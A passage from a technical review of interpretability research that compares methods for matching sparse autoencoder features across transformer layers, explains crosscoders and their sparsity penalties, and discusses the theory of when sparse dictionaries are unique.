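To see how long features last, the team matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those in every later layer. The similarity ratings fell gradually, but the paired latents remained noticeably similar for about five layers. The team also tried composing permutations, for example mapping layer 10 to layer 12 by applying the permutation from 10 to 11 and then the one from 11 to 12. The composed permutations were close to the direct match for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from it over longer distances.

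Some drift is inevitable because errors accumulate. If each step finds the right partner 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 59% of five-step paths are correct at every step. Forced pairing makes this worse. Once the Spanish latent is paired with the Latin latent, every later step follows Latin phrases.

One of SAE Match's baselines weakens Paulo and Belrose's suspicion that Gemma Scope's shared random seed explains some of these matches. If the latents had stayed close to a shared starting point, latent 7 at one layer would tend to resemble latent 7 at the next. But pairing latents by their original numbers gave a high squared error, so most features can't have kept the same number from one layer to the next, though a minority might have.

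### Skipping a layer

If features only change order between layers, the pairing should let us skip a layer. To test this, Balagansky and colleagues encoded the residual stream with the earlier layer's SAE, reordered the code with the permutation, and decoded it with the later layer's SAE. They then replaced the model's true activation at the later layer with this reconstruction. From about layer 10 onward, the model's prediction error on ordinary web text rose only slightly.

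They also measured how much of the later activation's variance the reconstruction explained. Their formula divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activation, which gives the unexplained share. But they treat higher values as better, so the results are presumably one minus that ratio. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, define explained variance this way in their comparison of matching methods.

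In the most informative baseline, which used no matching, the team reconstructed the earlier layer's activation with that layer's SAE and passed it on as if it were the later layer's. Folded matching did about as well as this copy in the later layers and worse in the early ones. A random permutation would have ruined the reconstruction, so the experiment shows that paired latents have similar directions. But matching didn't improve on copying, and the small loss from skipping a layer mostly reflects how little one layer changes the residual stream.

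Explained variance after matching again depended on sparsity. With five pairs of SAEs at layers 20 and 21, it was highest at about 70 active latents per token. SAEs with fewer active latents reconstructed the activations less well, and with more than 100 it became hard to pair all the latents correctly. The team also tried changing only closely matched latents to the later layer's directions and leaving the rest as they were. Requiring a closer match generally raised the explained variance, as we would expect if many of the forced pairs are wrong. They concluded from a further layer-skipping test on Llama-3.1-8B that the method isn't limited to Gemma.

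### Matching without one-to-one pairs

Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features clearly don't match one to one. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, avoided the one-to-one restriction by comparing activations instead of weights. They briefly tried the cosine between decoder directions but found it unpromising. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 and an existing set of SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer, then computed the correlation between every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. They counted a latent as "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. They counted a latent with no such match in the next layer as having disappeared, and one with no such match in the previous layer as new.

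Some latents passed through many layers, such as a chain for the word "panic" that runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between each latent and the next. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. The SAE Match ratings showed the opposite trend, improving with depth. The two studies used different models, and requiring a correlation of 0.95 is much stricter than requiring a similar description, so neither trend is a safe generalization about transformers.

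Balcells and colleagues also found relations that no one-to-one pairing can represent. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 fires almost only when two latents at layer 1 are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other latents resemble an OR gate, firing when either of two earlier latents is active. SAE Match would keep at most one of the two links and might pair the other earlier latent with an unrelated one.

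A latent might seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE fails to capture a feature that is still there. Balcells and colleagues checked this by projecting the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the missing latent's direction, and they found no sign of the feature. They suggest that such features may have split or merged. But the projection only measures the old direction, so it would also miss a feature whose direction had changed. In a separate test, deleting an earlier latent had a larger average effect on the later latents most similar to it, but the relationship was weak.

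Laptev and colleagues, whose team includes two people who worked on SAE Match, also match features by their decoder weights, but without the one-to-one rule. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the latent with the highest cosine similarity in the previous layer's residual stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If only the residual-stream similarity is high, the feature was probably already there. If only the MLP or attention similarity is high, the feature is probably new. High similarity to both the residual stream and one of the layer's outputs suggests that the layer modified an existing feature. Repeating this layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of the feature's history.

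In one flow graph, a latent for particle physics at layer 24 traces back to latents for scientific measurements in the early layers. At layer 7, the cosine similarity is only 0.3 with the previous residual stream but 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification. The team interprets this as the MLP adding something to an existing feature.

The links were tested on 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 by deleting each latent's predecessors from the model's activations and checking whether the latent switched off. Deleting the closest match worked much better than deleting a random choice from the five closest, so the ranking matters. But this is weak evidence of how the model computes the later latent, because the residual stream copies forward what it already holds. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing a contribution of length 10 along the first lowers the projection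 onto the second by 9. In another test, which sorted latents by which of their matched predecessors were active on the same token, the largest group had no active predecessors.

Laptev and colleagues then used flow graphs for steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. To suppress scientific themes, they chose ten latents by reading their descriptions, built flow graphs from them, and asked the model to continue a sentence about theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini scored each continuation for topic and coherence. Weakening related latents at many layers worked better than weakening only the original ten. When they promoted a theme such as religion or weddings, steering at many layers strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

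Flow graphs are useful for finding related latents, but they aren't strong evidence that linked latents are the same feature. The multi-layer version changes more latents than the baseline, and the team selected graphs partly by checking that the descriptions stayed on topic.

Cao and colleagues compared the weight-based methods with their own, which describes each latent by the tokens that activate it most. Their method represents those tokens as residual-stream or MLP vectors at the target layer, then measures how far apart two latents' sets of vectors are. A language model judged whether the latents in each of 100 sampled pairs had similar meanings, and the table gives the share it judged similar. "Composed" means that they matched neighboring layers and chained the results.

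| Model and layers | SAE Match | Highest cosine | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 to 6 | 55.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 to 11, direct | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 to 11, composed | 6.8% | 7.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 to 13 | 17.2% | 20.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 to 25, direct | 6.6% | 10.0% | 33.6% |
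| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 to 25, composed | 11.2% | 9.4% | – |

Letting several features share a partner helps somewhat between neighboring layers. Laptev and colleagues likewise found that matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity explained more variance than any permutation they tried. Composing matches, which they recommend for distant layers, did much worse than direct matching in GPT-2 and made little consistent difference in Gemma.

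The weight-based methods do especially badly on MLP outputs, likely because these are not running sums, so there is less reason for consecutive MLPs to use the same directions. The scoring probably also favors Cao and colleagues' method, since the captions given to the judge are based on the same kind of top-activating tokens that the method uses for matching.

Their explained-variance figures are another reason not to rely on that measure. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, a baseline reached 0.9863, almost the same as SAE Match at 0.9867, even though only 8.6% of the baseline's pairs were judged similar.

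Matching can also let a latent divide its weight among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues do this for SAEs trained at the same location, using optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent's mass is its average squared activation. If one SAE has a punctuation latent and the other splits it into a comma latent with three quarters of the mass and a full-stop latent with one quarter, the transport plan matches the punctuation latent to both in those proportions. This handles splitting, but the plan must assign all the mass, so a latent with no true counterpart still receives partners, although the high cost shows that they fit badly.

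### Matching leaves the dictionaries unchanged

All these methods compare SAEs after training and don't change their decoder directions. If the SAEs at layers 5 and 6 have both merged "tree" and "sidewalk" into one latent, the two merged latents will match almost perfectly, and matching won't split either one.

An analyst can still use matching to select latents, either by keeping only those with a close match at the next layer or by training ten SAEs for layer 5 and keeping the one that agrees best with layer 6. The selected latents may well recur more often across training runs, since most latents in GPT-2 with a close next-layer match were stable. But this only chooses among directions that training has already found, so it doesn't reduce the number of dictionaries that fit layer 5 equally well. To reduce that number, the training objective has to include agreement between layers, as it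 does in a crosscoder, which in effect groups latents across layers while it learns them.

Even a close match doesn't guarantee that two latents have the same role. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of deleting a latent carries over to its match in a second SAE, using the image model DINOv2. At layer 6, 208 of 512 strong matches failed this test. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so matching does do better than chance.

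### What can we conclude from a failed match?

A latent at layer 5 may lack a match at layer 6 because the model has dropped the feature or now represents it in a different direction. Or the layer-6 SAE may have happened to divide the activations differently, as two SAEs trained on layer 5 might. The chance of this depends heavily on dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs on one of their text-embedding models, they found a match in the second run for 91.8% of latents with a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5% with a dictionary of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an SAE with 15 latents.

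Suppose half of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768 have a match at the next layer. If a second SAE on the original layer would match only 54.5% of the latents, the change of layer accounts for very little of the shortfall, so the result doesn't show that the model discards or transforms half of its features in a single layer.

Training several SAEs at each layer would separate these explanations better. If a latent recurs in most runs at layer 5 but never appears at layer 6, the model has probably dropped the feature or changed its direction. We could then compare activations to find out which, because a feature that has only changed direction should still have a latent at layer 6 that fires on the same tokens. If a latent doesn't recur at layer 5, its absence from layer 6 is no evidence about the model.

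Some GPT-2 features that seem to vanish between layers 0 and 1 may only have changed direction, so their activations are worth checking too. Cho and colleagues found that 86.8% of layer-0 latents had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3. But in the same SAEs, Balcells and colleagues found a "panic" latent at layer 0 whose activations have a correlation of 0.97 with those of a latent at layer 1. Other latents they list, such as one for the word "pad", have correlations of 0.99 between the same layers.

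## How does a crosscoder make layers share one set of features?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in an October 2024 research update, which they asked readers to treat like preliminary results presented at a lab meeting.

### One code for all layers

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix E_ℓ for each layer ℓ. For a given token, it multiplies each layer's activation vector by that layer's encoder, adds up the results and sets negative entries to zero (the ReLU function). This produces a single code z for all L layers. A separate decoder matrix D_ℓ then reconstructs each layer from that code:

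z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E_L h_L + b)

ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ

Each latent therefore has one activation but L decoder vectors, each with its own direction and length. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖ + … + ‖d_i,L‖)

Here d_i,ℓ is the decoder vector of latent i at layer ℓ. The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. SAEs usually prevent this by fixing every decoder vector's length at one, but in a crosscoder the lengths need to vary so that a latent can be strong at one layer and weak or absent at another.

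The earlier feature that turns by 60 degrees contributes (4, 0) at layer 5 and (2, 3.46) at layer 6. Suppose a latent has encoder weights (0.5, 0) at layer 5 and (0.25, 0.43) at layer 6. Each layer adds about 2 to the sum, so the activation is 4, and decoder vectors of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) reconstruct both layers. If the feature is present at layer 5 but gone by layer 6 on another token, the activation is 2, and the latent outputs a half-strength feature at both layers, with a squared error of 4 at each. No other activation gives a lower total error, so the crosscoder needs a second latent to reconstruct this token well.

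The crosscoder constrains the code by requiring each latent's contributions to the different layers to stay in the same proportion on every token. It leaves the directions free, so a latent's decoder vector at layer 6 can be unrelated to the one at layer 5.

The encoder can also give a layer zero weight. In the example, weights of (1, 0) at layer 5 and zero at layer 6 would give the same activation of 4 on the first token. *fmxcoders* (2026), which proposes a modified crosscoder, reports that in practice only one or two layers drive the average latent's activation in a standard crosscoder, even though the decoder vectors have similar lengths at many layers.

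The basic crosscoder is an SAE with a longer input. Joining the activation vectors from all 12 layers of GPT-2 gives one vector h of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. If we put the encoder matrices side by side and stack the decoder matrices, the two equations above become z = ReLU(E h + b) and ĥ = D z + c, the same form as an SAE's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) wrote out the same algebra in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* for a crosscoder that joins two models instead of two layers. The layers' squared errors add up to the squared error on the joined vector, so the only difference from an SAE is the sparsity penalty.

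A crosscoder's directions can therefore be ambiguous for the same reasons as an SAE's. The joined vector holds more information than any single layer, which may rule out some wrong dictionaries, but the learning problem has the same form.

Layers in a crosscoder share latents only if sharing lowers the loss. The architecture doesn't force them to. Suppose a crosscoder has 18,000 latents for 18 layers. The first 1,000 could read and reconstruct only layer 1, the next 1,000 only layer 2, and so on. That crosscoder would be equivalent to 18 separate SAEs, and its loss would equal the sum of theirs.

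### Why would a feature span several layers?

One reason Lindsey and colleagues expected features to span layers is that features persist in the residual stream. In their hypothetical model, separate SAEs find 13 features, although only three are distinct. The duplicates also clutter any diagram of how the model computes. MLPs at two successive layers combine features 1 and 2 into feature 3, and a diagram with 13 features needs ten arrows to show features carrying over to the next layer and four more to show the computation. An ideal crosscoder would need only three latents and two arrows, one to the third latent from each of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as letting features "jump" across layers that only pass them on.

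The other reason is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly. It extends ordinary superposition, where a feature is spread over several neurons in the same layer, to neurons in different layers. Because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, adjacent layers such as 5 and 6 receive nearly the same input, and we can think of them as two almost parallel branches. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can divide one step between two layers.

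Suppose one neuron in layer 5's MLP fires for features A and B, and one in layer 6's MLP fires for features A and C. A dictionary trained only on the first MLP's output can't distinguish A from B, because both produce the same vector. A crosscoder trained on both outputs can, because A activates both neurons and B activates only the first. Here the extra layer rules out a dictionary that merges A and B, in addition to shortening the description.

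This advantage is clearest for MLP outputs. The residual stream after layer 6 contains both MLPs' outputs, so an ordinary SAE there could also separate A from B. It is unclear how much models rely on cross-layer superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no published bound on how many features a model could store this way.

### Two sparsity penalties

The penalty above adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors. An SAE on the joined activations would instead use the length of the joined vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. The choice affects whether layers share latents.

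Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 3 at layer 5 and length 4 at layer 6. We could replace it with two latents that fire on exactly the same tokens, one for each layer. The reconstruction would be identical, but the penalties (before multiplying by λ) compare as follows:

| Penalty | One shared latent | Two single-layer latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of lengths | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
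| Joint length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

With the sum penalty, the two solutions have the same loss. Minder and colleagues showed that this holds in general, so the loss doesn't determine whether a feature gets one shared latent or a separate latent for each layer. Separate SAEs don't have this ambiguity, because training them doesn't involve grouping latents across layers.

In practice, the limited size of the dictionary favors sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this for two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared latent is penalized twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent that serves only one. When there are too few latents to represent every feature, training therefore favors shared ones. By the same argument, a larger dictionary should weaken the pressure to share.

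The joint penalty favors sharing, but it does so for any latents that fire together, whatever they represent. For a latent with a length of 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum penalty is 18, while the joint penalty is only √18, or about 4.2. The joint penalty therefore strongly favors spreading a latent over many layers. This is one reason Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum, which keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They also wanted to find layer-specific latents. If neither of these matters, they consider the joint penalty reasonable, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model.

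The two penalties also have different effects on weak features. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 4 at layer 5, and the feature leaves a trace of length 0.5 at layer 6. With λ = 1 and the layer-5 vector held fixed, the loss under the sum penalty is lowest when the layer-6 vector is zero. Under the joint penalty, the best length is about 0.44. The sum penalty can therefore make a latent look specific to one layer even when its feature is present in both.

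Delisle and Tan found the same difference in crosscoders trained on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. At the weakest sum penalty they tried, 7% of latents belonged almost entirely to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16, while the joint penalty and TopK produced no such latents. TopK, which *fmxcoders* lists among the usual options, also favors shared latents, because a shared latent takes up only one of the k places, while two single-layer latents take up two.

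### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share much structure by training crosscoders on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a language model and comparing them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. They used the sum penalty with the same coefficient throughout and rescaled each layer's activations so every layer counted about equally. For each compute budget, they varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best combination.

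For the same total number of latents, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss than the 18 SAEs. A crosscoder can always reproduce what the 18 SAEs do, so some advantage is guaranteed if training works well, and only the size of the gap is informative. Lindsey and colleagues take it as evidence of a lot of redundant, linearly correlated structure across layers. But a large gap would also appear if layers simply copied activations from one to the next. If all 18 layers held identical activations, a crosscoder with 1,000 latents would do as well as 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each.

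Each crosscoder latent has encoder and decoder weights at all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 1,000 latents takes as much compute to train as those 18 SAEs with 18,000 latents in total. At large budgets, the crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoders did best as a description of the whole model, where they achieved a much better trade-off than the SAEs between reconstruction error and the number of latents active on a token. The team summed this number across all 18 SAEs, so if 20 features persist through every layer, the SAEs use 360 active latents and a crosscoder needs only 20.

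An analyst could in principle get the same saving by training separate SAEs and grouping latents that fire together. Lindsey and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice, partly because of the randomness in SAE training.

A crosscoder avoids this matching step, but the randomness may remain. A second crosscoder might group and divide the features differently, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report a comparison between training runs. Their results on loss, compute and active latents measure how economical the dictionary is, and a more economical dictionary isn't necessarily more accurate, as the merged "sidewalktree" latent illustrates.

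A single code may also describe some layers better than others. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, trained crosscoders on the residual stream of a four-layer model that writes simple stories, taken before the first layer and after each of the four. The share of variance left unexplained was 3.5 to 4.5 times higher after the last layer than before the first. They didn't compare this with separate SAEs, so the later activations may simply be harder to reconstruct.

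### Restricting what a latent can read

The basic crosscoder is "acausal", because its latents can use activations from layer 10 to help reconstruct layer 2. This is fine for describing a model but awkward for explaining how it computes, since nothing at layer 10 can have caused what happened at layer 2. Other versions restrict which layers a latent reads and reconstructs:

| Version | Each latent reads | Each latent reconstructs |
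|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Local window | K neighboring layers | the same K layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only what the model computes afterwards |

Lindsey and colleagues widened the local window from one layer to all 18, hoping that a small window would keep most of the benefit while using less training compute. The loss fell at a fairly steady rate as the window grew, so no small window captured most of the gain. A crosscoder with a local window did about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same compute. If most features had stayed within five or six layers, we would expect the gains to level off around that width.

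The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less so than separate SAEs, but it needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal version to do equally well. One likely reason is that each of its latents can read only one layer. If a feature first appears at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 7 on others, it needs two latents.

Strictly causal crosscoders include the cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers. Strictly causal crosscoders can't capture what attention does, because attention brings in information from other tokens and the crosscoder reads only one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest treating attention as a fixed linear step for a given prompt, or using a weakly causal crosscoder for the attention outputs.

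The largest public set of crosscoders uses the weakly causal version. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained these crosscoders for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

To save compute, the team initialized each crosscoder with latents from trained single-layer SAEs. Combining the SAEs directly would have included many latents for the same concept at different layers, so the team went through the layers in order. Each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar ones at later layers, as measured by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. This procedure uses feature matching to initialize a crosscoder rather than to compare finished dictionaries.

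After training, the decoder vectors still had a fairly high cosine similarity with their starting values. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the single-layer latents were already good approximations of what the crosscoder needed to learn. Training may instead have settled into the nearest good solution, and would have settled into a different one if it had started from different SAEs. In that case, the crosscoder would inherit whatever was arbitrary in those SAEs. Starting several crosscoders from SAEs trained with different seeds would help decide between these explanations.

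### How latents change with depth

The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer shows where the crosscoder uses that latent. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths across the layers for 50 randomly chosen latents from the 18-layer model. Most peaked at one layer and faded in both directions. Some faded abruptly, but they often faded gradually, and many latents had substantial decoder vectors at most or even all layers.

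We would expect a gradual rise from cross-layer superposition, where several layers each contribute part of a feature. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could also mean that one layer creates the feature and the next amplifies it. They think distinguishing between the two would require studying the underlying circuits.

The directions also changed across layers. In some latents, the direction drifted about as quickly as the length faded, while in others it stayed fairly stable. Still other latents remained strong throughout the model while their directions changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent was strong. The team concluded that the residual stream doesn't just pass these features along unchanged.

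A second crosscoder suggests that some of the drift comes from MLPs. It encodes the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructs both that vector and the MLP's output. Comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors separated the latents into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. The sum penalty may exaggerate this separation, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents in crosscoders that compare two models.

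For the shared latents, the directions before and after the MLP were weakly positively related on average, with a lot of variation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features without changing them much but write them along a different axis, which would make the features' directions drift. If an MLP writes a vector half as long as the original and perpendicular to it, adding the two turns the feature's direction by about 27 degrees.

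Drift, unlike the savings in latents, could make the choice of dictionary less arbitrary. If features change direction in different ways across layers, those differences might rule out some of the wrong dictionaries that fit a single layer.

But a decoder vector can drift even when no feature has turned. At each layer, it is the vector that best predicts that layer's activations when the latent is active, and this can include other features. Suppose "tree" keeps the direction (1, 0) at every layer, but from layer 6 onward the model adds an equally strong feature for "outdoors", with direction (0, 1), whenever a tree is mentioned. A single latent that covers both has decoder vectors (1, 0) at layer 5 and (1, 1) at layer 6, a turn of 45 degrees, although neither feature has changed direction. The measured drift therefore probably comes from both features that turn and new features that always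 accompany old ones.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't systematically test whether their latents were interpretable. Crosscoder latents seemed to them about as interpretable as SAE latents, and those that peaked at a particular layer seemed to resemble the latents of an SAE trained on that layer. If they're right, joint training doesn't produce very different latents from separate training, at least near the layer where a latent peaks.

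### A simpler description than the model itself

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that crosscoders describe the model less literally than earlier methods do. Neurons are part of the network, whereas SAE latents are an abstraction, and crosscoder latents are more abstract still because they describe activity at many layers as one thing.

Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction error back as a separate term makes the description match the model's activations exactly at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues call this an isomorphism with the original model. The description can still be wrong about how the model produces those activations. For example, if a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature that a weakly causal crosscoder reads at layer 1, an analyst could draw an arrow straight from layer 1 to layer 10. But in the model, MLPs at layers 3 and 6 may have rewritten the feature along the way,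 and disabling either would break a connection that appears direct in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such causal descriptions probably differ from what the model does, but they think the gain in simplicity may well be worth it.

The gap causes a practical problem when researchers test a latent by deleting it. An SAE latent has one direction to remove, but a crosscoder latent has one at every layer. *Research sprint single-model crosscoder feature ablation* compares three ways of deleting or steering crosscoder latents because it wasn't clear which would be most useful. If deleting the feature that turns by 60 degrees at layer 5 already removes it at layer 6, also subtracting the layer-6 decoder vector would leave it at −4 instead of 0. The right way to delete the latent depends on how the model computes the feature, and researchers can't tell that from the crosscoder's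 code and decoder vectors.

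## What can agreement between layers determine in theory?

A crosscoder is an SAE on joined activations, so results about sparse dictionaries apply to it. Some give conditions under which a vector has only one sparse code. Others address the harder question of when a whole dataset has only one dictionary.

### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we already know the dictionary D and want the code with the fewest active latents that reconstructs an activation exactly. Let m be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in D. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that a code is the unique sparsest one if its number of active latents is less than

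(1 + 1/m) / 2

With m = 0.6, the limit is 1.33, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. With m = 0.3, the limit rises to 2.17 and the guarantee covers up to two.

The proof compares two codes for the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of directions that sums to zero. Nearly orthogonal directions can cancel only if there are at least 1 + 1/m of them, so the two codes together must have at least that many active latents. If one code uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

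A sharper version of the test replaces 1 + 1/m with the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. As Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, the cosine test is popular because cosines are easy to compute, while finding the spark requires searching through subsets of directions. But the cosine test can greatly underestimate how many latents can be active in a unique code. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, so every code with up to 384 active latents is unique. Any set of 16,384 directions in that space includes a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035, so the cosine test covers at most 14 active latents. The GPT-2 SAEs of this size described earlier use 64. Failing the cosine test is therefore weak evidence that a code is ambiguous.

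### Identifying the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn both D and the codes. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives conditions under which the data determine both. In the simplest case, no two codes with k active latents may produce the same vector. For each latent, the combinations of active latents that include it must also have only that latent in common. Each combination needs enough data points with sufficiently varied activations.

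For example, suppose nine latents are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and each data point activates one row or one column. Each row and column share exactly one latent, so the six combinations are varied enough, and the theorem requires at most 1,014 data points. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the general formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁶ data points. That many are sufficient but not necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how few would be enough.

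Learning the right directions doesn't determine the codes either. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two training runs could learn all four directions and still activate different latents for this vector. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined.

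### What joining layers can gain

The arguments about joined layers from here on are original derivations, not published theorems, unless they name a source.

Let rᵢ,ℓ be the length of latent i's decoder vector at layer ℓ, and let Rᵢ be the length of its joined vector. The cosine between the joined vectors of latents i and j is

cosᵢⱼ = Σ_ℓ (rᵢ,ℓ rⱼ,ℓ / Rᵢ Rⱼ) cosᵢⱼ,ℓ

where cosᵢⱼ,ℓ is their cosine at layer ℓ. If every latent has the same length at every layer, this is a plain average. In general the weights add up to at most 1, so joining layers can't produce a larger cosine than the largest one at a single layer.

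Suppose one pair of latents has a cosine of 0.6 at layer 5 and 0 at layer 6, while another pair has the reverse. Each layer alone has m = 0.6. If no other pair has a joined cosine above 0.3, the joined dictionary has m = 0.3, and the guarantee covers two active latents instead of one.

Many latents would gain less than this. If both latents in a pair have length 4 at layer 5 and length 1 at layer 6, layer 5 gets 16/17 of the weight and the cosine only falls from 0.6 to 0.56. Most of the latents that Lindsey and colleagues plotted peak at one layer. Feature drift helps only if features drift differently, because rotating the whole space leaves the cosines between features unchanged.

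In the best case, joining all 12 layers of GPT-2 would give 9,216 dimensions, and the smallest possible m for 16,384 latents would fall to 0.007. The cosine test would then cover 73 active latents. But this would require the layers to have nearly unrelated geometries, which they don't, because the residual stream copies too much from each layer to the next.

### Why a linear layer excludes nothing

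Suppose layer 6 is a linear function of layer 5, so that h₆ = A h₅ for some matrix A. Take any dictionary D that fits layer 5 exactly:

h₅ = D z, so h₆ = A D z

The dictionary AD therefore fits layer 6 with the same code z. This works for every dictionary that fits layer 5, including the correct one and one that merges "tree" and "sidewalk", so requiring exact consistency between the layers excludes none of them.

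If the map between two layers is linear, twenty features that lie in a plane at the first layer can't spread over more dimensions at the second, because a linear map sends a plane to a plane, a line or a point. Real layers aren't linear, but Poduval and colleagues' linear maps explained much of the variance in later layers, so much of the apparent agreement between layers can't help choose a dictionary.

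Training may still select one of these dictionaries. A crosscoder's sparsity penalty depends on the lengths of its decoder vectors, and A may stretch some directions more than others. Two dictionaries with equal loss at layer 5 might then have different losses in the crosscoder. That difference would come from the penalty, not from new evidence about which features the model represents.

Joining layers can raise the guarantee from one active latent to two even when the added layer is linear and so excludes nothing. Suppose a dictionary has two latents whose directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 5, and A maps these to (1, 0) and (0, 1) at layer 6. Their cosine is 0.6 at layer 5 and 0 at layer 6, so the joined cosine is 0.3 and the guarantee rises to two. But layer 5 already determined the code, because any two non-parallel directions in a plane give every vector in it exactly one code.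 The cosine test at layer 5 was too weak to detect this.

The same holds for larger dictionaries. Any combination of directions that cancels at layer 5 also cancels after multiplication by A, so the joined dictionary has the same spark as the layer 5 dictionary. Joining the layers gives a better certificate of uniqueness, but it doesn't make any more decompositions unique.

Noise can make the second layer useful even when the map is linear. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that when the cosines between latent directions are low and few latents are active, the error in the recovered code grows at most in proportion to the noise. In the two-latent example, suppose every coordinate at each layer has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The scaled difference between the two activations, (z₁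 − z₂)/√2, is the hardest quantity to estimate. Its error is σ/√0.4, or 1.58σ, from layer 5 alone and σ/√1.4, or 0.85σ, from both layers. Two copies of layer 5 with independent noise would give 1.12σ, so the improvement comes partly from averaging and partly from the better-separated directions in the second layer.

This calculation assumes that the two layers have separate errors. The "noise" in an SAE is whatever the dictionary fails to describe, and the residual stream carries much of that forward too. If layer 6's noise is exactly A times layer 5's, the second measurement adds no information.

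### What a nonlinear layer can exclude

A nonlinear layer can rule out dictionaries that fit the previous layer equally well. Suppose layer 5 has two dimensions and represents three features, p, q and r, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). On every token, r is active together with either p or q. If p has strength 2 and r has strength 5, the activation is (5, 4).

A rival dictionary without r reconstructs this vector as 5 times p's direction plus 4 times q's. It also needs two active latents, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has no reason to prefer either dictionary. (An L1 penalty would favor the correct one, because 2 + 5 is less than 5 + 4.)

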